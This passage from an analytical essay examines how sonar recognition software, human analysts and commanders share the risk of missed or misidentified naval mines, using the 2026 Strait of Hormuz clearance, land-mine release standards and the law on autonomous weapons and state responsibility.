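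| Search | Alerts | Mines kept | False alarms kept | Chance that at least one mine remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search above | 59 | 8.6 | 5 | 79% |
| Lower threshold: software finds 98% of mines and flags 20% of other objects | 208 | 9.3 | 20 | 51% |
| The same, but the busier operator keeps only 85% of real mines | 208 | 8.3 | 20 | 84% |
| Two independent searches at the original settings | 117 | 9.8 | 10 | 19% |

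The lower threshold helps only if the operator can handle three and a half times as many alerts. If she starts rejecting more than about one in eight real mines, the channel becomes more dangerous than it was at the stricter setting. An engineer who tests only the software would see the improvement from 90% to 98% but miss the added danger.

The risk of leaving mines behind also depends on whether misses are independent. Suppose all ten mines are the same model, and there is a 14.5% chance that the software fails to recognise that model. The average number left behind is still 1.45, but there is an 85.5% chance that none remains and a 14.5% chance that all ten do. A second search also helps less when misses share a cause. If sand has buried a mine, another pass with the same sonar will probably miss it again, and the 19% in the table is too optimistic.

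If each remaining mine had a one-in-ten chance of damaging the first ship to pass, that ship would face a risk of about 14% after the original search. The officer in charge has to decide whether to accept that risk without knowing that there were ten mines to begin with.

### Looking afterwards or reacting on the spot

Radio waves barely travel through seawater, and underwater sound signals carry too little data to stream detailed images. Navies have therefore usually sent a vehicle along fixed tracks and studied its recordings after it returned. Analysts can compare neighbouring images, consult older surveys and look at places the software did not flag. However, somebody must then send a vehicle back to each suspicious object, and an enemy may have laid more mines during the delay.

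A vehicle with recognition software on board can react to a suspicious object at once. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group, it can interrupt its search to take pictures from other angles, surface to alert an operator and wait for instructions, or call in a more specialised vehicle. Dr Phil Chapple, who developed the group's software, warned that a vehicle that responded to every rock or fish would never get anywhere.

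When images are analysed later, the detection threshold affects which ones a person looks at first. When the vehicle analyses them on board, the threshold also affects where the vehicle goes before anyone has looked at the images. A run of false alarms can then drain the battery and leave part of the channel unsearched, so false alarms can lead to missed mines. A vehicle that stores its images can still support a full analysis later, if commanders are willing to wait for one.

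Pailhas and colleagues demonstrated how one vehicle can hand over targets to another off Portugal in September 2022. An underwater vehicle called MUSCLE surveyed the seabed with high-resolution sonar while running recognition software. It sent possible targets to a command system, which could assign them to a second vehicle that carried an acoustic camera. Software also produced a report for people to read. The team used a common messaging system with standard tasks such as identifying or clearing a mine. Planners can assign a task, or a vehicle can take an unassigned one itself.

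The trial covered only identification and reporting. If a navy added a vehicle with an explosive charge and let it accept clearance tasks, the same network could go from a sonar image to an explosion without anyone checking the object. That might bring the network within the definition governments adopted in Geneva. A classification mistake that an operator watching a video feed might have caught could also harm divers and passing submersibles.

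### How well the equipment performs

The example's assumption that software finds 90% of mines may be too optimistic. In one comparison from the Portuguese trials, a new algorithm found 56% of the targets with a score above 0.5, while the older detector found 28%. If the software in the example found 56% of the ten mines and the operator still kept 95% of those, an average of 4.7 mines would remain, and the chance of leaving at least one would be 99.8%.

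These results do not give a general success rate for mine hunting. A lower score threshold would have found more targets, and Pailhas and colleagues do not report how many false alarms accompanied the 56%. The new algorithm combined eight neural networks, which the vehicle's processor could not run in real time alongside its other work, so the researchers ran it afterwards. A navy that wants a vehicle to react immediately may have to accept weaker recognition than it could get by waiting.

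Chapple thought a trained operator could generally do better than software, because people know what is likely to be in a given place. But he noted that operators tire and start to miss things. A navy can use software to search hours of monotonous images and an operator to judge the contacts, but it should measure how well the two work together.

The United States has sent its main unmanned mine-hunting equipment to sea without completing initial operational testing. The equipment is a "mission package" for the littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters. It includes a helicopter that hunts mines and a robotic boat that sweeps them by imitating a ship's sound and magnetic field. The Navy declared the package ready for initial operations in March 2023, although this testing was incomplete, according to *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, an entry in that year's report from the Pentagon's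 testing office, DOT&E. DOT&E recorded no operational test of the package in fiscal year 2024, and its 2025 entry again recorded none.

The Navy nevertheless certified the package in June 2025 as a replacement for its older minehunters in the Middle East. Three littoral combat ships replaced four Avenger-class ships that had been based in Bahrain, according to Navy Times (2026). The Avengers had wooden hulls and weak magnetic fields, so they could work in or near a minefield. The new ships have aluminium hulls and must stay outside the minefield, and therefore depend on their helicopters and unmanned craft.

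On 13 March 2026, two weeks into the war with Iran, the testing office said the Navy had not supplied enough data to determine whether the ship and package were effective. The missing data concerned two helicopter systems, one that finds mines with a laser and one that destroys them. Several retired Navy captains told Military Times (2026) that the new ships were less effective than the old ones, while the head of the Navy defended the package. The lack of data does not prove the captains right, but the Navy had retired the older ships before it could show how the replacement performed, so commanders had no tested figure for estimating how many mines a search might leave behind.

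### Destroying mines and routing ships

Iran began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz after the war started. Reuters sources put the number at about a dozen in March. In June, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, said there were about 80 in key shipping lanes. The American military began clearing a passage on 11 April.

The equipment for the US operation to clear the Strait of Hormuz included robotic boats towing sonar and two types of underwater drone, Kingfish and Knifefish, according to an April report in the South Korean newspaper Asia Today. Experts told the paper that such equipment could cut the time needed to survey a lane from weeks to days. The operation still took about four months. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of small teams working mostly at night.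 After sonar found a suspected mine, divers could approach it from an inflatable boat and attach a charge, or the team could send a robot to destroy it.

Faster surveys do not make these later stages much faster. Bill Hamblet, a retired Navy captain, told the *Financial Times* that a diver usually has to swim to the mine after it is detected. The three American ships that normally carry the mine-hunting package do not seem to have led this work. Newsit's Greek summary of the same account reports that tracking data had shown the usual mine-countermeasures ships outside the Gulf since early June. The clearance therefore provides little evidence of how well the complete package works.

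Other countries also prepared to help. In June 2026, Britain put a new underwater mine-disposal system aboard the support ship *Lyme Bay* while it planned a multinational clearance operation with France (Schuler, 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*). The British force reached the Middle East later that month (Schuler, 2026, *UK Minehunting Force Arrives in Middle East*).

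Ships can often avoid a minefield before anyone has cleared it. *Scoping Study on DRDC Toronto Future Research Regarding Naval Mine Countermeasures* (Pavlovic, Ho and colleagues, 2012) quotes a NATO definition that includes confining ships to routes with few or no mines. In June, officials considered the main lanes through Hormuz unsafe and advised ships to use a cleared route to the south, along Omani waters, according to World Israel News' *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A search for such a route only has to find a path with few suspicious objects and need not identify every object. A false alarm may cause no more than a detour.

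But routing ships around mines gives power to whoever says where the mines are. In April, Iran warned of mines in the main lanes and directed ships to a route beside its own coast. Asia Today cited shipping data showing that 15 of the 27 large merchant ships that had recently crossed the strait used the Iranian route. Pavlovic and colleagues had noted years earlier that merely claiming to have mined an area can have effects like those of real mines. A thorough survey can disprove such a claim, but it will convince only people who trust whoever carried it out.

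### Declaring the Strait of Hormuz clear

On 25 August 2026, President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the international waters of the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Admiral Cooper made the narrower claim that American forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. That same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which warns merchant ships about threats, said drifting or uncharted mines could still be in or near those lanes. *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reported all three statements and noted that surveys were continuing throughout the strait.

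Cooper and the center could both be right. Forces can destroy every mine they find in a lane and still miss others. If all 80 mines that the shipping agency counted were in the search area, and each had a 99% chance of being found and destroyed, there would be a 55% chance that at least one remained. The real figure could be higher or lower, and the United States has not published its detection rates or the number of mines it destroyed.

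Mine hunters can describe this residual risk with a map. Software on board MUSCLE sorted the seabed into types and calculated the risk remaining in each part of the search area. Finding nothing on smooth sand is good evidence that no mine is there, but among boulders the sonar may simply have been unable to pick one out. The map is only as reliable as the estimates of how well the sonar detects mines. Canadian researchers who joined NATO minehunters for an exercise in 2011 listed planning and risk-calculation software among the areas that needed work.

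Central Command said in November that more than 4,000 commercial vessels had crossed under American protection in recent months. If none of them hit a mine and all faced the same independent risk, that risk was probably below about 1 in 1,300 per crossing, at the usual 95% confidence level. This supports the claim that the protected routes are safe, but it does not cover waters the ships avoided. Some mines also explode only after a set number of ships have passed, so the crossings may not be independent tests.

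Iran's Revolutionary Guards demanded independent evidence of the clearance in late October, according to The Tribune's *Strait of Hormuz shipping routes cleared of Iranian sea mines*. Iran had an obvious interest in keeping shipowners afraid, but they could reasonably ask for the same evidence. Publishing the search tracks and detection rates would let outsiders test the claim, though it would also show a minelayer where American searches were weakest. The United States could instead let the International Maritime Organization examine the records in private.

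Even a perfect search shows only that a lane was clear when the vehicle passed. On 30 August American forces attacked rocket launchers that they said were preparing to fire mines into the Strait of Hormuz. On 29 November they destroyed an Iranian drone boat before it could lay mines, as Schuler (2026) reported in *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*. Central Command said the main routes remained clear. Such a statement is much more useful to a captain if it gives the date of the last search.

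### Working out who laid the mines

A sonar contact can show where a mine is, but rarely who laid it. In *US CENTCOM claims shipping lanes open in Strait of Hormuz*, Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports that Cooper said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had laid the mines his forces cleared. The inference is fairly strong here because Iran said it had mined the waterway. When nobody admits laying a mine, investigators need the mine's design and markings, or an eyewitness account or sensor record of someone laying it.

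Recognition software is of limited help in working out who laid a mine. In the Portuguese trials, it correctly identified the shape of 64% of Manta mines and 48% of Rockans, another model. Even knowing a mine's model would not prove who laid it, since countries sell mines to one another. Blowing up a mine where it lies can also destroy its markings, so photographs from the identification stage may be the only evidence left.

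Matching serial numbers may not be enough to prove who laid a mine. In April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine in the Gulf. The United States found other mines nearby with serial numbers in the same series as those on mines from an Iranian vessel it had caught laying them the year before. Four days after the explosion, it retaliated by attacking Iranian oil platforms. In its 2003 judgment in the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice called the evidence that Iran was responsible "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

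In 2026 investigators have often had to establish whether there was a mine. Schuler's *U.S. Rejects Iran’s Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe* (2026) reports that in September Central Command disputed Iran's claim that a Panama-flagged tanker had hit a mine, and blamed an Iranian attack instead. By November Iran's Guards were reporting mine strikes daily, but naval experts doubted these reports, according to Stickings and Watkins's *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Iran Reports More Tanker Blasts Near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that analysts at two American research institutes suggested drones or cruise missiles had caused some of the damage.

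The position of the damage can help to show whether a ship was hit by a mine or a projectile. A projectile that hit the tanker *Al Salam II* in August made a small hole just above the waterline, whereas a seabed mine explodes underneath a ship. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports that by 1 December the Joint Maritime Information Center had counted 17 tankers struck since early November, and no official authority had confirmed Iran's claims about mines. A new sonar survey near an explosion would be useful evidence, but even if it found no other mines, the ship could have hit the only one.

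### Land mines and "all reasonable effort"

On land, civilians need to farm the fields and let children walk to school, so those who clear mines for civilian use aim to release whole areas rather than a single safe lane. An army that only has to get its vehicles through a minefield during a battle may accept a narrow path and more danger.

The International Mine Action Standards, which the United Nations maintains, set out how to release land. Surveyors first interview residents and study records, accidents and old battle lines. If they find no good reason to suspect an area, they can remove it from the list of hazards. Where suspicion remains, teams enter with detectors, dogs or machines to find the mines, clear the ground that contains them, and then release the rest.

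Drones with ordinary cameras can spot craters, trenches and mines on the surface before anybody walks in. Thermal cameras can sometimes find buried mines because the ground above them warms and cools at a different rate. The charity Humanity & Inclusion has used this effect in the deserts of northern Chad. Elsewhere, vegetation, depth and wet soil can hide the same kinds of mines. A detection is therefore good evidence for adding an area to the hazard map, but the lack of one rarely justifies removing an area.

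Recognition software may also do much worse on unfamiliar ground. In *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines* (2020), Jasper Baur and colleagues tested a neural network on drone photographs of small plastic mines. Its accuracy was 99.3% when the test images came partly from settings it had already seen, but 71.5% on images it had not seen at all. A team choosing such software for a new district should give more weight to the lower figure.

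The standards require "all reasonable effort" rather than proof that every mine has gone. This means the minimum acceptable effort to identify contaminated land or to remove the mines and the suspicion of them. A team has met the standard when further work would take an unreasonable amount of resources for the result expected. Interviews may be enough for a field where farmers have ploughed safely for ten years and nobody remembers any fighting, but they would be far from enough beside a former front line.

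The standard should become more demanding as drones get cheaper. If another flight over a suspicious field costs a few hundred dollars, it is hard to call requiring one unreasonable, even if requiring a second search on foot would be. But a flight cannot replace a search on foot where grass hides the ground from the camera.

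## Who is responsible when a mine detector is wrong?

A navy sends an unmanned vehicle to survey a shipping channel. An engineer wrote its recognition software, an officer set the alert threshold, an analyst checks the alerts, and a commander decides when to declare the channel clear. The search can miss a mine that later sinks a ship. The team can blow up a harmless object, such as a repeater, the metal cylinder that boosts the signal on an undersea cable. Or the government can use a detection to accuse or attack someone who laid no mines.

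Lawyers and philosophers have written very little about mine detectors. Most of the answers rest on analogies with targeting law, land-mine clearance and an old case about a lighthouse. Those analogies suggest the duties in this table, but no treaty lists them.

| Who | Missed mine | Harmless object destroyed | Wrong accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Test on the expected seabed and mines, and report what the software misses | Report which harmless objects it confuses with mines | Keep a guess about the model separate from any claim about who laid it |
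| Officer who sets the threshold | Choose a setting the analysts can keep up with, and record why | Mark known cables and wrecks for extra checks | Tell later users how many false alarms to expect |
| Analyst | Avoid rejecting real mines, and report images too poor to judge | Identify the object before anyone detonates a charge | Report what she saw and how sure she is |
| Commander who declares the area clear | State the area, the date of the last search and the residual risk | Check for divers, cables and wrecks before approving | Have photographs taken before the mine is destroyed |
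| State | Warn shipping and investigate losses | Repair the damage or pay for it | Prove the facts before using force |

### The mine that the approver never sees

Requiring a person to approve each explosion can save a cable that the software wrongly flagged as a mine, but it can't protect a ship from a mine the software missed, because the approver sees only what the software flagged. If the software flags 90% of mines, one in ten will remain even if the approver makes no mistakes. If she rejects 90% of false alarms, she prevents 90% of the unnecessary explosions.

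After a mine sinks a ship, investigators may find the analyst's name on every decision about that stretch of seabed. But unless she rejected an alert about the mine, blaming her would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over. The people who built the software, set its alert threshold or planned the search are more often responsible, because they knew the search would miss some mines and could have reduced the number.

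The engineer's main duty is to measure the software's detection rate honestly. One way is to place dummy mines in similar water and count how many the system finds. If it finds all of 29 dummies, the engineer can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of dummies of that kind on that kind of seabed, because a system with a 90% detection rate would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The result does not apply to another model of mine or to a rockier channel. An engineer who reports the figure without stating those limits is at fault if a commander relies on it outside them.

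Whoever plans the vehicle's tracks makes a similar choice. The planning software that Pailhas and colleagues describe can minimize the average chance of missing a mine or make coverage even. In a channel with four equal strips, one plan might miss 2% of mines in three strips and 30% in the fourth, an average of 9%, while another misses 10% everywhere. The first plan has the lower average but is worse for a tanker that sails along the fourth strip, so the planner should not choose it unless somebody keeps ships out of that strip.

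The analyst is at fault if she accepts images she knows are too blurred to judge. But the Defence Science and Technology Group notes that both tiredness and other tasks can distract operators, and her superiors decide how many tasks she has.

The commander cannot remove all the risk, so her most important duty is to describe it accurately. A captain who is told "We searched this lane on Tuesday and estimate a 5% chance that one mine remains" can decide whether to wait, but one who is told only "The lane is clear" cannot weigh the risk. The estimate serves as the "tolerance level" that Simpson and Müller propose for autonomous weapons, and it is easier to justify here because the people at risk can learn of the danger and refuse it. Deckhands have less choice than shipowners, although some have contracts that let them decline to enter a war zone.

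If everyone did their part and the ship still sank, the navy may owe an explanation without anyone in it deserving blame. Whoever laid the mine is still at fault for the death, because they meant it to destroy a ship, and the searchers' failure to find it does not lessen that guilt. Missing a mine is not a war crime, since the searchers did not attack anybody.

Investigators must also establish that the mine was there during the search. A drifting mine can enter a lane after a perfect survey, and Deccan Herald lists drifting mines among the types that Iran may have. An enemy can also lay new mines after a survey. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Royal Navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945 without finding a mine. The International Court of Justice accepted evidence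 that the mines were laid after those sweeps. Today, dated sonar images would make it much easier to determine whether a mine arrived after a search.

### Who must clear the mines, and who pays

The main treaty on naval mines is the Eighth Hague Convention of 1907. It requires those who use anchored contact mines during a war to take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping. When the war ends, each side must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid. For mines laid off the enemy's coast, the side that laid them must tell the enemy where they are, and each side must clear its own waters. The United States is a party to the convention, while Iran signed but did not ratify it.

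The treaty's wording covers only mines that explode on contact, not those that react to a ship's noise or magnetic field. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, applies similar duties to modern mines and permits neutral states to clear mines laid unlawfully. The manual is not binding, though many lawyers regard much of it as customary law.

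None of these rules required the United States to clear Iran's mines while the war continued. But a navy that chooses to clear a lane and announces that it is safe may take on a duty of care. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a barge ran aground after a lighthouse went dark. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse, but once it had led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take due care to keep it working. A navy that announces a lane is clear leads sailors to rely on it in the same way. A shipowner could use the analogy to make a good moral argument but might not be able to sue, because the statute in that case excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime.

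Suing a contractor might be easier. PortNews' *US Navy clears all mines from international waters in Strait of Hormuz* reports, citing two American officials, that Navy drones found more than 100 suspected mines and that private contractors then removed or detonated them. According to Schuler, Admiral Cooper instead credited Navy divers, SEALs and aircraft from four services. The two accounts may describe different parts of the operation. The *Hencely* decision suggests that contractors could not claim the government's protection from lawsuits if they skipped work the Navy had ordered, but they probably could if they followed an order to leave an area unsearched.

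A state that knows of mines in its waters has a clear duty to warn ships. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for mine explosions in the Corfu Channel because nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge and it had given no warning. The court also held that the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions, partly to collect mines as evidence. The usual shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz are largely in Oman's territorial waters, so peacetime clearance there would need Oman's agreement, regardless of President Trump's reference to "international waters".

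On land, a separate agreement under the CCW, Amended Protocol II, makes each party responsible for the land mines it used and requires clearance after active hostilities. It does not apply to anti-ship mines. The International Mine Action Standards leave liability to national law but encourage governments to decide in advance when it passes from the clearance organisation to the authorities. Typically, an organisation that followed the approved procedures is no longer liable after handing over the land, but one that skipped part of the field remains liable. The standards also call for an investigation when a mine is found on land recorded as cleared.

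This arrangement sensibly protects careful deminers from ruin, since few organisations would otherwise release a field. It is fair to farmers only if the government compensates those who are hurt, which a poor country emerging from war may be unable to do.

Sea lanes lack a comparable handover. The navy that searched a lane can sail home, and merchant captains may not know whom to ask about its records. Schuler reports that Iran and Oman have proposed a joint mine-clearing project and a shared corridor. If they go ahead, they could name one body to receive the search records, publish the residual risk and answer claims. They would have to agree on that body beforehand, since each could otherwise blame the other's half of the search.

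### Blowing up the wrong thing

An operator who must approve the destruction of a suspected mine can prevent it if the object is harmless, so she bears more of the responsibility. She is at fault if she destroys what live video clearly shows is a cable repeater. But if she sees only a grey blur and has orders to destroy anything she cannot rule out as a mine, whoever gave the orders is at fault.

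Such orders can still be reasonable, because detonating an unidentified object on bare sand uses a charge and some time, while leaving it may lead to the loss of a ship. The threshold officer and the commander are at fault if they apply the same rule beside a cable, because charts would have shown them where to be more careful. The engineer is at fault only if she failed to report confusion that she knew about or should have found in testing.

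The Hormuz figures do not show how often this happened. The 100 or more suspected mines exceed the International Maritime Organization's June figure of about 80, but that figure was an estimate, and the contractors may have lifted some objects without exploding them.

### Is destroying a mine an "attack"?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mostly govern attacks, so it matters whether neutralising a mine counts as an attack. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Blowing up an enemy mine is a violent act against enemy equipment, and the definition includes defence. On those grounds, destroying an enemy's mine during a war is an attack on a military objective, and it is easy to justify because a mine has no peaceful use.

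On the opposite reading, the violence has to be directed at the enemy's forces, and mine clearance only removes a danger, as a bomb-disposal team does in a city street. This fits ordinary speech better, and it fits the many cases with no adversary, such as clearing one's own mines or clearing mines after a war. But an army that blows a path through a minefield to advance is plainly fighting, and it would be strange if the same explosion stopped being an attack because tankers came through afterwards.

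The better view is therefore that neutralising an enemy's mine in wartime can be an attack, but clearing mines in peacetime is not. The wartime conclusion is easier to support under the San Remo Manual, because its definition of an attack omits the words "against the adversary". No court seems to have ruled on the point.

At sea, it matters less whether mine clearance counts as an attack. Article 57 of the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths and damage in military operations at sea, and mine clearance in wartime is a military operation even if it is not an attack. The San Remo Manual adds a duty to take care not to damage cables and pipelines that do not serve only the warring parties. An officer who approves an explosion without checking a cable chart has therefore probably broken a rule either way. She has not committed a war crime, because the offence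 of attacking civilian objects requires intent.

Calling neutralisation an attack would strengthen the case for a legal review of the software under Article 36, because the vehicle would then be a means of attack. A detector that only reports contacts would still be harder to bring under that review.

### When does a mine hunter become an autonomous weapon?

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the December 2025 draft from Geneva mentions vehicles that destroy mines, so the status of these vehicles depends on how one reads the documents' general terms.

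| Equipment | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under the Geneva definition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey vehicle with sonar only | Excluded as an unarmed platform | Outside, because it cannot engage anything |
| Robotic boat that sets off mines by imitating a ship | Probably outside, because it selects no target | Probably outside, for the same reason |
| Explosive vehicle that an operator steers through a cable | Probably excluded as a manually guided munition | Outside, if it cannot act without the operator |
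| Vehicle that destroys only the contacts an operator has picked | Semi-autonomous, with no senior review | Outside, unless it is capable of skipping that step |
| Vehicle that finds and destroys mines unaided | Autonomous, and probably subject to senior review | Inside |

The Department of Defense excludes mines and unexploded ordnance from the directive. The exclusion is more naturally read as covering mines used as weapons, such as those an American ship might lay, not devices used against mines. A manufacturer might argue, however, that it also exempts a robot that destroys mines or unexploded ordnance.

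A mine-destroying robot would also have trouble qualifying for an exemption from senior review. One exemption is for defending crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, and a mine that has lain on the seabed for a month would not easily count as either kind of attack. Another, for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, could apply to a robot that escorts the Navy's own drone boats but not to one that clears a lane for tankers.

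Two vehicles can together select and attack a target even if neither does both alone. Suppose a survey vehicle finds a mine and sends its position to a second vehicle, which carries the charge and destroys whatever is there. Sari (2026) points out that an "operator" in the directive is always a person. The survey vehicle's software therefore cannot be the operator who selects the target, and the pair is an autonomous weapon, even though the owner might argue that the second vehicle attacks only targets that somebody else has selected.

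The Geneva definition leads to the same result. The GGE on LAWS draft does not require the parts of a system to share a hull, and the target can be an object. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that many governments, including those of New Zealand, Brazil and Switzerland, objected to the word "lethal" partly because autonomous weapons can also destroy objects. The chair kept the word but added a paragraph explaining it.

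Calling the robot a safety tool would not help its maker, because on the chair's reading only the robot's capabilities count. If an officer approves ten particular contacts, the robot attacks a group of targets that a person chose, but if she orders it to destroy everything that scores above 0.9, the software chooses from a class. The maker's best remaining argument is that a demolition charge is not a weapon, since quarries use explosives too. That argument works for a civilian company clearing mines after a war, but it is weak for a navy destroying enemy mines during one.

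Governments may still create an exception, since the December draft left room for one. An exception for mine clearance would be easy to defend if it covered only objects under water or in the ground and did not let manufacturers relabel ordinary attack drones as mine-clearance equipment.

The vehicle with no charge, which causes the most dangerous error, falls outside both sets of rules. Officials could bring it within the directive by treating the detector and the explosive vehicle as parts of one weapon system, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing targets to operators. Even then, the directive would do little about missed mines. Its rules on failures concern "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that nobody meant to target, such as blowing up a cable. Sailing a tanker over a mine that the software missed does not count as one.

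The Pentagon's general AI principles apply to the detector and call for testing it within its defined uses. A rule on detectors would be more useful to the tanker if it required a published or independently checked detection rate for each type of mine and seabed.

### How much approval does a mine need?

The first argument for lighter control is that the target is not a person. A naval mine is also military by nature, so it meets the limits on targets that the ICRC (2026) proposes. Letting the robot act alone keeps people away from the minefield and sometimes from enemy fire. Deccan Herald, reporting on the first days of the Hormuz operation, warned that clearance crews might still be exposed to Iranian attacks.

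The need for speed is a weaker reason to let an underwater mine-clearing vehicle act without human approval than it is for a ship's defence gun. Most mines stay where they are, so the vehicle can usually surface and ask an operator before destroying one. Asking takes time and uses battery power, and the delays add up in a large minefield, but the operator doesn't have to answer within seconds.

The objection is that people and valuable objects may be near the targeted mine. Divers worked in the Strait of Hormuz, and an underwater blast can injure people at a much greater distance than the same charge would in air. A wreck may contain human remains or fuel. A strange object may be another country's sensor or submersible, and destroying it could draw that country into the conflict. An operator who sees an unfamiliar shape can stop and ask what it is, but recognition software may give it a high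 score as a mine if nothing like it was in its training data.

Lighter control is reasonable inside a small area if the commander has cleared it of divers and her charts and a previous survey show no cables or wrecks there. The order should expire after a few hours, and the vehicle should leave any object alone if the sonar image is poor. Outside that area, a person should identify each object before the vehicle acts on it. This follows Wood's approach to weapons that nobody can supervise. It suits mines better than the mobile targets he discusses, because a mine on the seabed is unlikely to move next to a school.

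If a navy has too few analysts for both jobs, moving some of them from approving obvious mines to checking images the software passed over could also save more lives. This would only help if the navy really moved them instead of cutting their posts.

### Blaming a supposed minelayer

In August 2026 President Trump announced "Zero Tolerance" for new mines and said, in Schuler's account, that any vessel trying to lay them would be "immediately and systematically destroyed". Suppose a drone spots a small boat lowering something heavy over the side, and software on a survey vehicle sent to the spot classifies an object there as mine-like. Fishermen in the Gulf lower dome-shaped wire traps from small boats, so one would expect both reports if this crew were fishing, and their apparent agreement does not establish that the crew laid a mine.

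A flag from the software can be weak evidence that a boat is laying mines. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 200 boats seen lowering something is laying a mine, and that the software flags 90% of mines and 5% of harmless objects. Of 10,000 such boats, 50 would be laying mines, and the software would flag about 45 of those mines and about 498 of the 9,950 harmless objects. The chance that a flagged object came from a minelayer would be 45 in 543, or about 8%. Good intelligence about a particular boat would raise that figure, as would a close look at the object, which stays in place.

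Most of the duty to be careful therefore falls on the people who use the detection. The analyst should report a contact as "mine-like" until somebody has identified it as a mine. If the software also suggests a model of mine, she should check the image quality, because Pailhas and colleagues found its guesses about shape accurate only when that quality was high. Even if the model is correct, she still would not know from it who laid the mine.

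A commander who orders an attack on the boat must do what is feasible to verify that it is a military target, and the cue is only part of what she has to consider. Waiting is risky, because a real minelayer may drop five more mines while she checks. She can reasonably fire at once if she can clearly see mines on the deck. If she has only a sonar contact and the boat is already heading home, she can follow it or have a patrol stop and search it. If she fires instead and kills a fishing crew, that would be hard to excuse as an honest mistake.

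States face a stricter test when they use a mine strike to justify attacking another country. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice accepted that the mining of a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence. But it placed the burden of proof on the United States and said the requirement that force be necessary was "strict and objective". A government therefore has little room to argue that it sincerely believed a faulty report, although some international lawyers would excuse a reasonable mistake. The United States still did not have to compensate Iran, because the case concerned a commercial treaty and the court found that the United States had not broken it.

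The court was equally demanding in 1949, when Britain suggested that Yugoslav ships had laid the Corfu mines. It said that such a serious charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here", and it never determined who had laid them. Britain still won, because it showed that Albania must have known about the mines. A government may therefore be able to prove that a state failed to warn of a mine without proving who laid it, and that claim does not give anyone a reason to sink a boat.
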